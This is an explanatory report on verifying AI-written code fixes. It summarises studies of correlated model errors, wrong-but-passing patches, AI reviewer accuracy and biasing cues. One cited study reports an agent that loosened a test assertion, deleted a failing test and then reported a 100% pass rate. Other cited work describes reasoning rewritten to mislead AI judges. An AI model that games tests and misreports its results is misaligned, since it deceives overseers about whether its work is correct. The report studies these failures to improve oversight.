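Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the same formula for joint errors to measure how much each term contributes. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether fixed statements were true. A *false agreement* occurs when two models both accept a false statement, just as two reviewers might both pass a faulty change.

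Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement in two ways. They recorded the probability it gave to answering "yes", and they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model. Two models might give the same wrong answer but represent the statement differently inside. If so, probes would provide more independent reviews than the models' answers do.

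The probes shared fewer errors than the answers because they made fewer errors; their errors were about as correlated. The models tended to answer "yes" too readily, which on its own produces false agreement, so Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold to make answers and probes accept equally many statements. False agreement then occurred on 13.3% of false statements for the answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. Most of that drop came from the product of the two error rates, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the correlation itself was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes.

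Pairing models from different families helped little. With that type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models. These models judged short statements without reasoning first, and none was reviewing another's work, so the percentages may not apply to code review.

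Measuring how often two models share errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way round this by asking about opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, because the statements can't both be true. But the test can't distinguish a pair that accepts only the false statement from a pair that accepts only the true one. It would therefore miss the error shared by two reviewers who firmly but wrongly believed that user numbers were unique across tenants.

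A different design doesn't seem to guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. In the cases where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. In some of these cases, the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, while every model applied the criteria literally.

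### What shared errors do to a vote

Developers often combine several models by majority vote. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that if voters err independently and each is right more often than not, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

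Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The first five supplied almost two of those, and adding more judges at the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

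A vote among independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli also checked whether the judges' errors overlapped because some items were hard. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. The models may still find the same items hard for reasons that people do not share. Some of the "correct" answers are also debatable because people disagreed about them, so a panel that unanimously rejects a narrow majority view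 is not always mistaken.

On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. That comparison favours the single judge, because Kohli chose it after seeing the results. Different models came first on different sets, so a developer choosing in advance might pick a worse one.

Voting is also a poor way to combine reviewers whose job is to find errors. Take three of the readers from the earlier example, who miss 20% of the easy errors and 80% of the hard ones. If the team acts only on errors that at least two of them report, it misses 10% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, or 50% overall, the same as a single reader. If it follows up every error that any of them reports, it misses only 26%, but it must also follow up every false alarm. Checking a suspicious cache key takes little time, but reviewers who complain about everything can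 raise more false alarms than the team can check.

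## Why should someone other than the fixer confirm a fix?

After a reviewer reports the faulty cache key, someone still has to change the code. The claim that the change fixed the leak can be wrong even if the reviewer was right about the fault. *Fix verification* means checking that a change removes the fault and breaks nothing else.

It is hard for a fixer to check its own fix because it bases both the change and the test on the same diagnosis. *ExecCritic* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that overlooks a condition in a bug report, repairs only the common case and then tests only the common case. Asking that agent for more tests may not help, because it could overlook the same condition in all of them. Even a fixer with no bias toward its own work would have this problem.

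*VerifierBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents wrote verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution to a task is acceptable. Sixteen verifiers contained a condition that the task did not justify. For eight of them, the agent had tested the verifier only on solutions that already met that condition, so every test came out as the agent expected. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

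In many set-ups, the same agent writes a fix and confirms it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to state the problem, explain how its test reproduces it, write the fix, and then run its own test to confirm that the fix works. In *ExecCritic*, one agent writes the test and another repairs the code. The test stays the same between revisions, so the repairing agent can't adjust it to suit the patch.

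A separate test can still miss the fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, describes one in which a dedicated tool wrote tests for 449 software problems. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed these tests, 50 (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests, which the model had not seen. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. The models then revised their patches using the results of the generated tests. Each model had 22 more patches that passed those tests, but the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so most of the apparent progress was not real. Both models are old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones.

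### How often programmers' fixes are wrong

The best-known figures for human programmers come from *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), which sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and had affected users. A blog post on the study, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), adds that almost half of the wrong fixes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

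Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at the same time, were the hardest to fix, and programmers got 39% of those fixes wrong. Operating systems have many such bugs, so the overall error rate may be lower for simpler software. The blog post also cites an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software quality, that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex and badly structured programs. The estimate leaves out repairs that fail to remove the old defect.

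Developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the wrong fixes. They may have made the same share of the correct fixes, so this doesn't show that newcomers make more mistakes. Yin and colleagues found that both the developers and the reviewers of wrong fixes usually knew too little about the code. An independent reviewer was not enough in those cases, which supports the earlier premise that a reviewer also has to be competent.

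The blog post lists two other causes, tight deadlines and a narrow focus. Fixers concentrate on the reported bug and often don't look for other places that need the same change. Testers concentrate on showing that the fix works and don't look beyond the specific problem. A second person who only repeats the fixer's demonstration is therefore likely to miss the same things.

### Checking a fix step by step

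A verifier can avoid depending on the fixer's diagnosis by working from the original report:

1. Reproduce the reported fault on the old code.
2. Run the same check on the new code and confirm that the fault no longer occurs.
3. Find out what caused the fault and whether the change removes that cause.
4. Try variants of the reported case.
5. Check that everything that worked before still works.

Suppose that, according to the report about the cache, staff at one company saw another company's customer records. The verifier sets up two tenants on the old version, and the service gives each a user 7. The verifier requests user 7's data in the first tenant, which puts that data in the cache, and then requests user 7's data in the second. The second tenant receives the first tenant's data, which reproduces the leak.

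Starting with the old code also shows that the agent's own test is weak. The test gave the two tenants different user numbers and passes on the old code too, so a pass on the new code is no evidence of a fix. In an example from UT Austin's cache slides, the programmer defends a test by the same standard, pointing out that it fails with the old key.

The verifier then repeats the check on the new version. The check that failed before must now pass, but it can pass for reasons other than the fix. For example, installing the new version of the cache restarts the service, which empties the cache. If the verifier then requests only the second tenant's data, nothing can leak, whatever the key contains, so the verifier has to store the first tenant's data again first. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that runs the same tests on the versions before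 and after a fix, each in a fresh environment. The system does not treat a change from fail to pass as sufficient, and also examines why the tests failed and what the fix changed.

Confirming a fix for a fault that depends on timing takes repeated runs. If the fault appears in one run out of ten and the fix did nothing, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten runs in a row will be clean. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 4%.

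The verifier also needs to make sure that the tests are intact. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent trying to get a set of tests to pass replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts almost any value. In another case it deleted a test it could not get to pass, and its final report showed a 100% pass rate. Wu and colleagues describe an older system for repairing the programming language PHP, in which the patched version of PHP helped run the tests that judged it. A verifier can avoid these problems by keeping a copy of the tests where the fixer can't edit it.

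To find out whether a fix has removed the cause, a verifier has to read the change as well as run it. A fixer could cut how long the cache keeps each answer from an hour to a second. A verifier checking by hand would probably be too slow to see the leak, but two tenants who asked within the same second would still share data. A verifier who read the code would see that the cache key has not changed, so the cause is still there.

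Variants matter because a fix can handle the exact case in the report and little else. The table shows four possible keys for the cache and what happens in three checks:

| Key after the fix | User 7 in tenants 1 and 2 | User 17 in tenant 1 and user 7 in tenant 11 | Same user asks twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User number only | Leak (both "7") | No leak | Finds the stored answer |
| Tenant number followed by user number | No leak ("17" and "27") | Leak (both "117") | Finds the stored answer |
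| Tenant number, colon, user number | No leak | No leak | Finds the stored answer |
| Tenant number, colon, user number, colon, time of request | No leak | No leak | Never finds the stored answer |

The second key includes the tenant and passes the original reproduction, but it leaks whenever two different pairs of numbers join to form the same digits. A reviewer who only checks that the tenant's number is present would approve it. The fourth key never leaks, but it stops the cache from working, and only the check for new faults would reveal that. That check should also cover other code that uses the key. If the code that deletes a user's stored data after an update still builds the old key, users will keep seeing outdated answers.

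*When A Bug Isn't Really Fixed*, a list by DevelopSense, starts with a fix that works on some platforms but not others. The service might build its cache key in separate places for the website and the phone app, so the verifier should try both.

For each variant, the verifier has to know the right result. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells agents never to take the expected answer from the current code's output, and describes doing so as the most common way a wrong patch survives review. The expected answer should come from the requirement, which for the cache is that no tenant ever receives another tenant's data.

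### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A *plausible-but-wrong patch* passes the available tests but fails stronger ones. Researchers have measured how common such patches are on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of each problem (an issue) and changes the code. The problem counts as solved if the changed code passes the project's own tests.

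In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stronger tests. They started with tests based on the issue and the official fix, and added more for affected lines of code that no test ran. They then had a model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed the tests, and added tests to catch those.

The first batch of new tests caught at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to cover the remaining lines raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking its incorrect result, so the share of code that tests run is a poor measure of how well they verify a fix.

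The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the full set rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted the published results for all 39 agents and found that the stronger tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 passing patches (18.6%).

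One task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but would fail if the password were stored as a number, because they did not convert it to text first. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but overlooked others.

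Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that checked for details of the official fix that another valid solution need not share. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the figures above.

Even manual inspection may not settle whether a passing patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe another study in which researchers ran 877 passing patches and the official fixes on the same inputs and looked for differences in behaviour. The researchers found suspicious differences in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the projects' full test suites. They inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

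### Can an AI reviewer catch the wrong patches?

Shen and colleagues gave 90 agent-written Django patches to three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from largest to smallest. All 90 had passed the original tests. They first used the stronger tests to label each patch correct or wrong, then rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

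Each reviewer received the issue and the code with the patch applied, and could run the program and write its own tests. It had no access to the internet, the official fix, the stronger tests or any message from the agent that wrote the patch. Every model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high *effort*, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The table's final column uses Shen and colleagues' figures for a scenario in which 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, the share of passing Django patches that the stronger tests reject.

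| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 12.5% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.1% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 8.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 12.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | 11.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 9.7% |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 14.3% |
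| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 13.8% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 10.3% |

The models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. More effort helped all three models, although Sonnet's gain narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Opus improved mostly between low and medium effort. Each review cost about 12 cents for Opus at high effort and less than a cent for Haiku.

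The figures in the last column follow from the two error rates. Let w be the share of incoming patches that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and f the false alarm rate. Then:

P(wrong | accepted) = w × a ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − f))

Of 1,000 incoming patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of the wrong ones and 785 of the correct ones. About 8.8% of the 861 accepted patches would therefore be wrong, roughly half the 16.7% rate before review. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, 32.5% of the accepted ones would still be wrong. To judge how far to trust an approval, a team therefore needs to know how often its fixes are wrong before review.

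These percentages are less precise than they look. Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches, so its true false alarm rate could easily be several times higher or close to zero. All the patches came from one project, and the models may have seen many of the official fixes in training. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the text of each issue, it reproduced on average 67% of the official fix's changed lines that were not already in that text.

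Knowing the official fix did not seem to help Opus reject wrong patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it could fully reproduce, compared with 31% for problems whose fix it could reproduce only in part. It may have accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered, or those problems may have been harder to review. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

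### Were the wrong patches really wrong?

A reviewer can reasonably accept a patch that does what the issue asks but fails a test for something else. Shen and colleagues therefore had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Of the 55 wrong patches, it judged that the issue required the behaviour for only 6, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test, and Shen and colleagues found their faults by comparing them with the official fix.

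The password patches from *SWE-ABS* illustrate how such a disagreement could arise. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention passwords stored as numbers, so one programmer might expect any competent fix to handle them, while another might consider them a separate request.

At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32 patches whose failing test checked something the issue did not require, but only 1 of the 6 where the issue did require it. If all 32 were correct, about 70 of the 1,000 patches in the calculation would be wrong before review. Of the 861 patches Opus accepted, about 24 would be wrong, or 2.8% instead of 8.8%. But about two thirds of the patches it rejected would be correct, compared with one third under the original labels.

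Neither version is certain. The judgments about the issues came from one model, which was also one of the reviewers, and no person checked them. Without the 32 patches, the sample is too small to confirm that high effort beats low effort for any of the three models. People also disagree about such cases. Wu and colleagues report a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

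The written reviews contain more information than the verdicts. Across all nine settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the fault that made the patch wrong. The model may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour, or may have failed to see why it mattered. A team that reads only the verdicts would miss these warnings. If the verifier passes the cache fix but mentions that tenant and user numbers run together, someone who knows the system should decide whether that can cause a leak.

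### Can reviewers tell a fixed version from a flawed one?

A good verifier should object to a flawed program and stop objecting once the flaw is fixed. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes to nine large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Almost all of the changes had introduced a security flaw. They paired each change with a *fixed companion*, a version that also contained the later repair, so the pairs could be used to test a verifier on both counts.

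Eight models reviewed the flawed and fixed versions without knowing what the flaw was. Another model then judged whether any of their findings explained the flaw's actual cause. The reviewers found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The judge credited no findings on the fixed versions.

The scoring rule guaranteed that seemingly perfect result. A finding earned credit only if it described the original flaw and the flaw was present in the code. A fixed companion doesn't contain the flaw, so any review of it would have scored zero, even one that wrongly insisted the flaw was still there. Yang and colleagues point this out and do not present the zero as a false-alarm rate.

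Their other figures suggest that the reviewers detected some repairs. Seven of the eight models reported fewer findings on the fixed versions, but only by 4% to 31%, and the eighth reported more. When a model's only finding on the flawed version had correctly explained the flaw, its report on the fixed version was empty 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding had been wrong. The fixed versions also contained other changes made in the meantime, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

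Most reviewers still reported something in the fixed versions, and 92% of the reports with findings named a file involved in the original flaw. Nobody checked those findings, so some may have been real problems of a different kind. A new complaint about the same file therefore doesn't prove that the fix failed. A report with no findings isn't good evidence that the fix worked either, because the same models missed many flaws that were present.

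In 68% of the misses on the flawed versions, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. One change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left part of the program pointing to memory it had already released, but four models reported that the program was failing to release memory. A programmer who acted on that diagnosis and then tested only for it could report a successful fix while the real flaw remained.

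These reviewers had a harder task than someone checking a fix, who knows the original fault. A direct test would give reviewers the original report with either a working or a failed repair, and count how often they accepted the failed repairs and rejected the working ones. Shen and colleagues came closer to this test because their reviewers had the issue, but they did not show them the same patch before and after someone corrected it.

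Yang and colleagues established which versions were flawed mainly by running the programs. They took an input that triggered the flaw and ran it on the version from before the flaw appeared, the flawed version and the repaired one. The failure had to occur only on the flawed version and match the known cause. Unrelated crashes and timeouts did not count. Automated checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 of the 265 cases, and people judged the other 48.

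Seven of those 48 were attempted repairs or safeguards that had left a flaw in place. In one, a programmer on the SQLite database had added a check on the size of a file header, but the check allowed for 30 bytes and the program needed 46. The input that had triggered the flaw still triggered it after the attempted repair, so rerunning that input would have exposed the failed fix.

Running the program did not always reveal a flaw. A flaw in Firefox let one part of the browser change a piece of text while another part was reading it. A test ran the affected code without an error, and only comparing that code with the later fix showed that it lacked the necessary protection.

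## What should the reviewer be told?

Someone who checks the cache fix could receive just the edited code or the whole history behind it. There are four kinds of information to choose from:

| Information | In the cache example | How it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | The edited file and the new test | Shows what the code does | The reviewer has to guess what the code is for |
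| Original request | The report of the leak and the instruction to fix the key | Shows what the user wanted | The user may have guessed the cause wrongly |
| Producer's reasoning | The diagnosis and the claim that the fix is correct | Explains choices that the code leaves unexplained | The reviewer may adopt the producer's mistake |
| Earlier reviewers' findings | A comment that the new test is too narrow | Saves repeated work and draws attention to unfamiliar errors | The reviewer may look only where others have looked |

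Suppose the cache keeps each answer for an hour. That is an error if customers must see changes within a minute, but a sensible choice if they only need daily figures. A reviewer who has only the code can't tell which it is. The producer's explanation might say, but it might also wrongly claim that user numbers are unique across the service, and a reviewer who believes that will approve the faulty key.

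The original request is safer because the user wrote it before the producer made any mistakes, but it can still contain the user's own mistakes. In the cache example, the user asked the agent to fix the key, which is a guess about the cause. The reviewer needs the goal of the request, which is that no tenant ever receives another tenant's data.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites a finding that about 44% of commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, omit either what changed or why. It also cites research linking missing reasons to more defects. Careless programmers may write worse notes and worse code, so the link doesn't show that reading the reasons helps a reviewer find faults.

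### Reviewing with and without the request

Song had the three outside models review the same 30 pieces of work with and without the original request. Their F1 scores were:

| Reviewer | With the request | Without it | Change in points | Change if failed reviews score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

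Withholding the request made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 and seemed to help the Gemini models a little. Recall rose for all three models, by 1.4 to 4.4 percentage points, while precision fell by about one point. Song suggests that a reviewer who can't check the work against a list of requirements has to judge it on its merits, and so notices problems that a reviewer with the list would overlook.

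These estimates are untested, and the last column shows how easily they change. Song left out 14 of the outside models' reviews because they crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. Eight of those were by Gemini 2.5 Flash without the request. Counting the failed reviews as finding nothing cuts that model's gain from 3.0 points to 0.9.

The averages also combine opposite results for different kinds of work. Without the request, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code but rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. With so few pieces of each kind, either change could be due to chance. New sessions of Claude scored 4.8 points higher without the request, but Song found that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057), and in the third run they scored higher with the request.

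A bigger problem is that Song planted errors a reviewer can recognise without knowing what the user asked for. For example, the code in one tutorial signed two types of login token with the same key, and one presentation script credited a protocol to the wrong company. Measuring how much it helps a reviewer to see the request would require errors that can't be recognised without it, such as storing answers for an hour when the user specified a minute.

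Other background information has had mixed effects. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models 350 real code changes and counted how many of the human reviewers' points they also raised. With only the change and a short summary, the models raised 15% to 31% of those points. All eight did worse when given information about the surrounding code, and worse again with outlines of the tests. Kumar blames attention spread too thinly over long inputs, but the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so length alone seems an unlikely cause.

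Extra context did help in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), which used 1,438 reviews of Go code. Combining the problems a model found with and without the added context improved coverage further. This indirectly supports reviewing the same work twice with different information.

### Explanations and favourable descriptions

Several experiments have kept the work the same and changed only what accompanied it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), models judged 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages. Some copies carried a comment stating that the code was correct. For the Python programs, the comment had these effects:

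| Judge | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no comment | 37% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, with comment | 49% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no comment | 19% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with comment | 35% | 83% |

The comment made both models more lenient towards all the programs. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they accepted more correct programs as well as more incorrect ones. That would still be a bad result for the cache, where a false acceptance does far more harm than a false alarm.

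A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, and GPT-4o accepted only 61% of the correct Python programs. An inaccurate explanation can therefore also lead a reviewer to reject good work. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove these effects. These models are old, but *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found a similar pattern when models chose between two versions of a program. Cues in the prompt improved accuracy when they favoured the right version and reduced it when they favoured the wrong one. Most of the judges in that study were small models, though a larger GPT-based judge was also affected.

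*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) tested newer models on files with known security flaws and on repaired versions of those files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the flawed files under neutral wording, but only 75.5% when the prompt described the code as secure. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 95.7% to 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Under neutral wording, however, Sonnet had also flagged about 96% of the repaired files, so its high detection rate was little evidence that it could recognise flaws. With the favourable description, it flagged 55% of them. The description made Sonnet miss more flaws, but its verdicts distinguished flawed files from repaired ones better. A reviewer that objects to almost everything may need some reason to be less suspicious, but giving it an unsupported assurance is risky.

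A producer's reasoning is usually longer and more persuasive than a one-line assurance. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' stated reasoning but left their actions and observations unchanged. This raised the judges' rate of false acceptance by up to 90%. Better instructions and more computation reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The rewritten reasoning was meant to mislead, so an honest but mistaken explanation may do less damage.

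Another remedy for a misleading account, besides withholding it, is to word it clearly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examined how the wording of a software tool's output affects models that verify an answer based on it. When the wording misrepresented how much the tool had covered or how certain its result was, the verifiers accepted false answers in 90 of 90 trials, but they accepted none of the same answers when the wording was clear.

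The researchers then took 46 false answers that agents had given after reading misleading output. Asking the verifiers directly whether each answer was correct did not reduce false acceptance. Supplying the missing facts reduced it somewhat, and doing both eliminated it. This part of the experiment included only false answers, so it can't show whether the verifiers would also have rejected more true ones. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer of the cache fix should receive the database layout together with the question "Can one tenant receive another's data?"

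### Comments from earlier reviewers

Programmers reviewing a code change usually see earlier comments as soon as they open it, whereas reviewers of scientific papers usually write their first reports without seeing one another's. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing earlier comments distracts later code reviewers. They had 85 developers each review one of two short programs, both of which contained two errors of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two errors of the same type.

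In the first program, the comment was about code that would crash if it received an empty value. Reviewers rarely look for this error because they expect other parts of the program to prevent it. Thirteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the second error of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. In the other program, the comment was about an ordinary logic error and made no significant difference.

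Spadini and colleagues also expected the comments to make reviewers overlook the remaining type of error, but found no clear evidence of this. In the first program, 14 of 21 developers with the comment found the unrelated error, compared with 14 of 17 without it (p = .275). They concluded that comments are useful reminders and saw no reason to hide them. With so few developers, though, the experiment could have missed a sizeable drop in detection. The comment was also correct, so the result doesn't show how a mistaken one would affect reviewers.

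A complete earlier review may have a different effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. Some started from a ChatGPT review that listed, on average, 42% of those problems. Their final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as those of developers who started without one. The developers who were given ChatGPT's review kept most of its points, focused on the lines it mentioned and added few of the planted problems it had missed, and they saved no time.

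Developers who found half the problems alone could have reached about 71% by then adding a ChatGPT list containing 42% of them, assuming that people and ChatGPT miss problems independently (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). The figure would be lower if they tend to miss the same problems, but seeing the list first did not help developers find more of the planted problems.

A single comment about an unusual error may remind reviewers to look for more, while a full list may lead them to think that someone has already finished looking. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes a related tendency, automation bias, in which people who receive automated recommendations are more likely to accept wrong ones and less likely to notice what the automation missed.

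There is less evidence on AI reviewers that see earlier findings. Song describes a pilot in which models at later stages could read earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. This result came from an earlier report whose conclusions Song has since chosen not to rely on.

### Judging first and reading the explanation afterwards

A reviewer can have the producer's explanation without starting from it. In staged disclosure, the reviewer receives the information in this order:

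1. The reviewer gets the work, the request and the means to check it, such as the database layout and a running copy of the program. The producer's account and earlier findings stay hidden.
2. The reviewer decides whether the work does what the request requires, then writes down a verdict, the reasons for it and any open questions.
3. The reviewer reads the producer's account and the earlier findings, and checks any factual claim that could change the verdict.
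4. The reviewer gives a final verdict and records which evidence, if any, changed it.

Suppose someone reviews the cache fix without seeing the database layout. In step 2, the reviewer writes that the key is safe only if no two tenants can have the same user number. In step 3, the reviewer reads in the producer's account that user numbers are unique. Someone who had read this at the start might have accepted it as background, but the reviewer now sees that the verdict depends on it and asks for the database layout. The producer may also explain that customers need only daily figures. If so, the reviewer can confirm this with the user and drop an objection to the one-hour storage time.

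The experiments on AI judges support hiding the producer's account from the reviewer at first, although many used old models or deliberately misleading text. The case for giving the reviewer the request rests mainly on reasoning, because Song's estimates lean slightly against it. Providing the request also has a drawback, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to find fault too readily when they judge code against stated requirements.

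Having reviewers write down a verdict before reading other opinions is a plausible safeguard, but none of these experiments tested it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers an automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. Spadini and colleagues considered a similar rule for comments from other people, but thought it would reduce knowledge sharing and lead different reviewers to report the same errors. If Trouche and colleagues are right that disagreement makes people careful, a reviewer who has already rejected the fix would probably also read the producer's defence more critically.

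Many reviewers already ask for the kind of evidence that step 3 requires. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about AI-written changes. Of the 195 whose answers the researchers could classify, 117 (60%) described asking for tests, logs or similar evidence when they reviewed such changes. This finding doesn't show that reviewers catch more errors when they get that evidence.

Seeing its earlier verdict can also make a reviewer less likely to change it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer less often when its first choice stayed visible, so a model might defend its verdict in step 3 only because it is in the conversation. A developer could give the first report and the producer's account to a new session and ask it to check only the points on which the two disagree. That limit may also prevent a surge of new complaints like the one Song saw after letting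 a reviewer question the producer and review again.

A team can share some earlier findings before step 3. Developers in Spadini and colleagues' experiment benefited from a reminder about a type of error they would not otherwise have considered. A team could therefore tell a new reviewer at the start to check what happens when two tenants use the same number, without saying which lines earlier reviewers questioned or what they concluded.

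## When does an independent reviewer add nothing or make the work worse?

Many AI reviewers edit the work as well as comment on it, and an edit can turn a correct program into a faulty one. These reviewers improve the work overall only if their edits fix more errors than they introduce. A reviewer who only comments leaves the work unchanged until someone acts on the comments.

### The break-even rule

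Let w be the share of the work that is wrong before the review. The reviewer repairs a share r of the wrong work and breaks a share b of the right work. The review raises the share of work that is right if:

w × r > (1 − w) × b

The reviewer's benefit and harm cancel out when the producer's error rate, w, equals b ÷ (b + r). Below that rate, the reviewer does net harm.

Suppose a reviewer repairs half of the faulty changes it sees and breaks 1 in 20 of the sound ones. It repairs more changes than it breaks only if more than about 9% of them are faulty (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If 30% of a team's changes are faulty, the reviewer repairs 15 in every 100 and breaks 3.5. If 5% are faulty, it repairs 2.5 and breaks about 4.8. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) warns of this effect in models that already answer most questions correctly, where even a low rate of harm can cancel a much higher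 rate of repair.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits each rate into two steps. To repair an error, a reviewer must notice it and then correct it, so r is recall multiplied by the success rate of its repairs. To break correct work, it must raise a false alarm and then make a damaging edit, so b is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the damage rate. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula and adds that noticing an error may not be enough. A model that never learned the right value can't supply it when told its answer is wrong, so recall can rise without improving accuracy.

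### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

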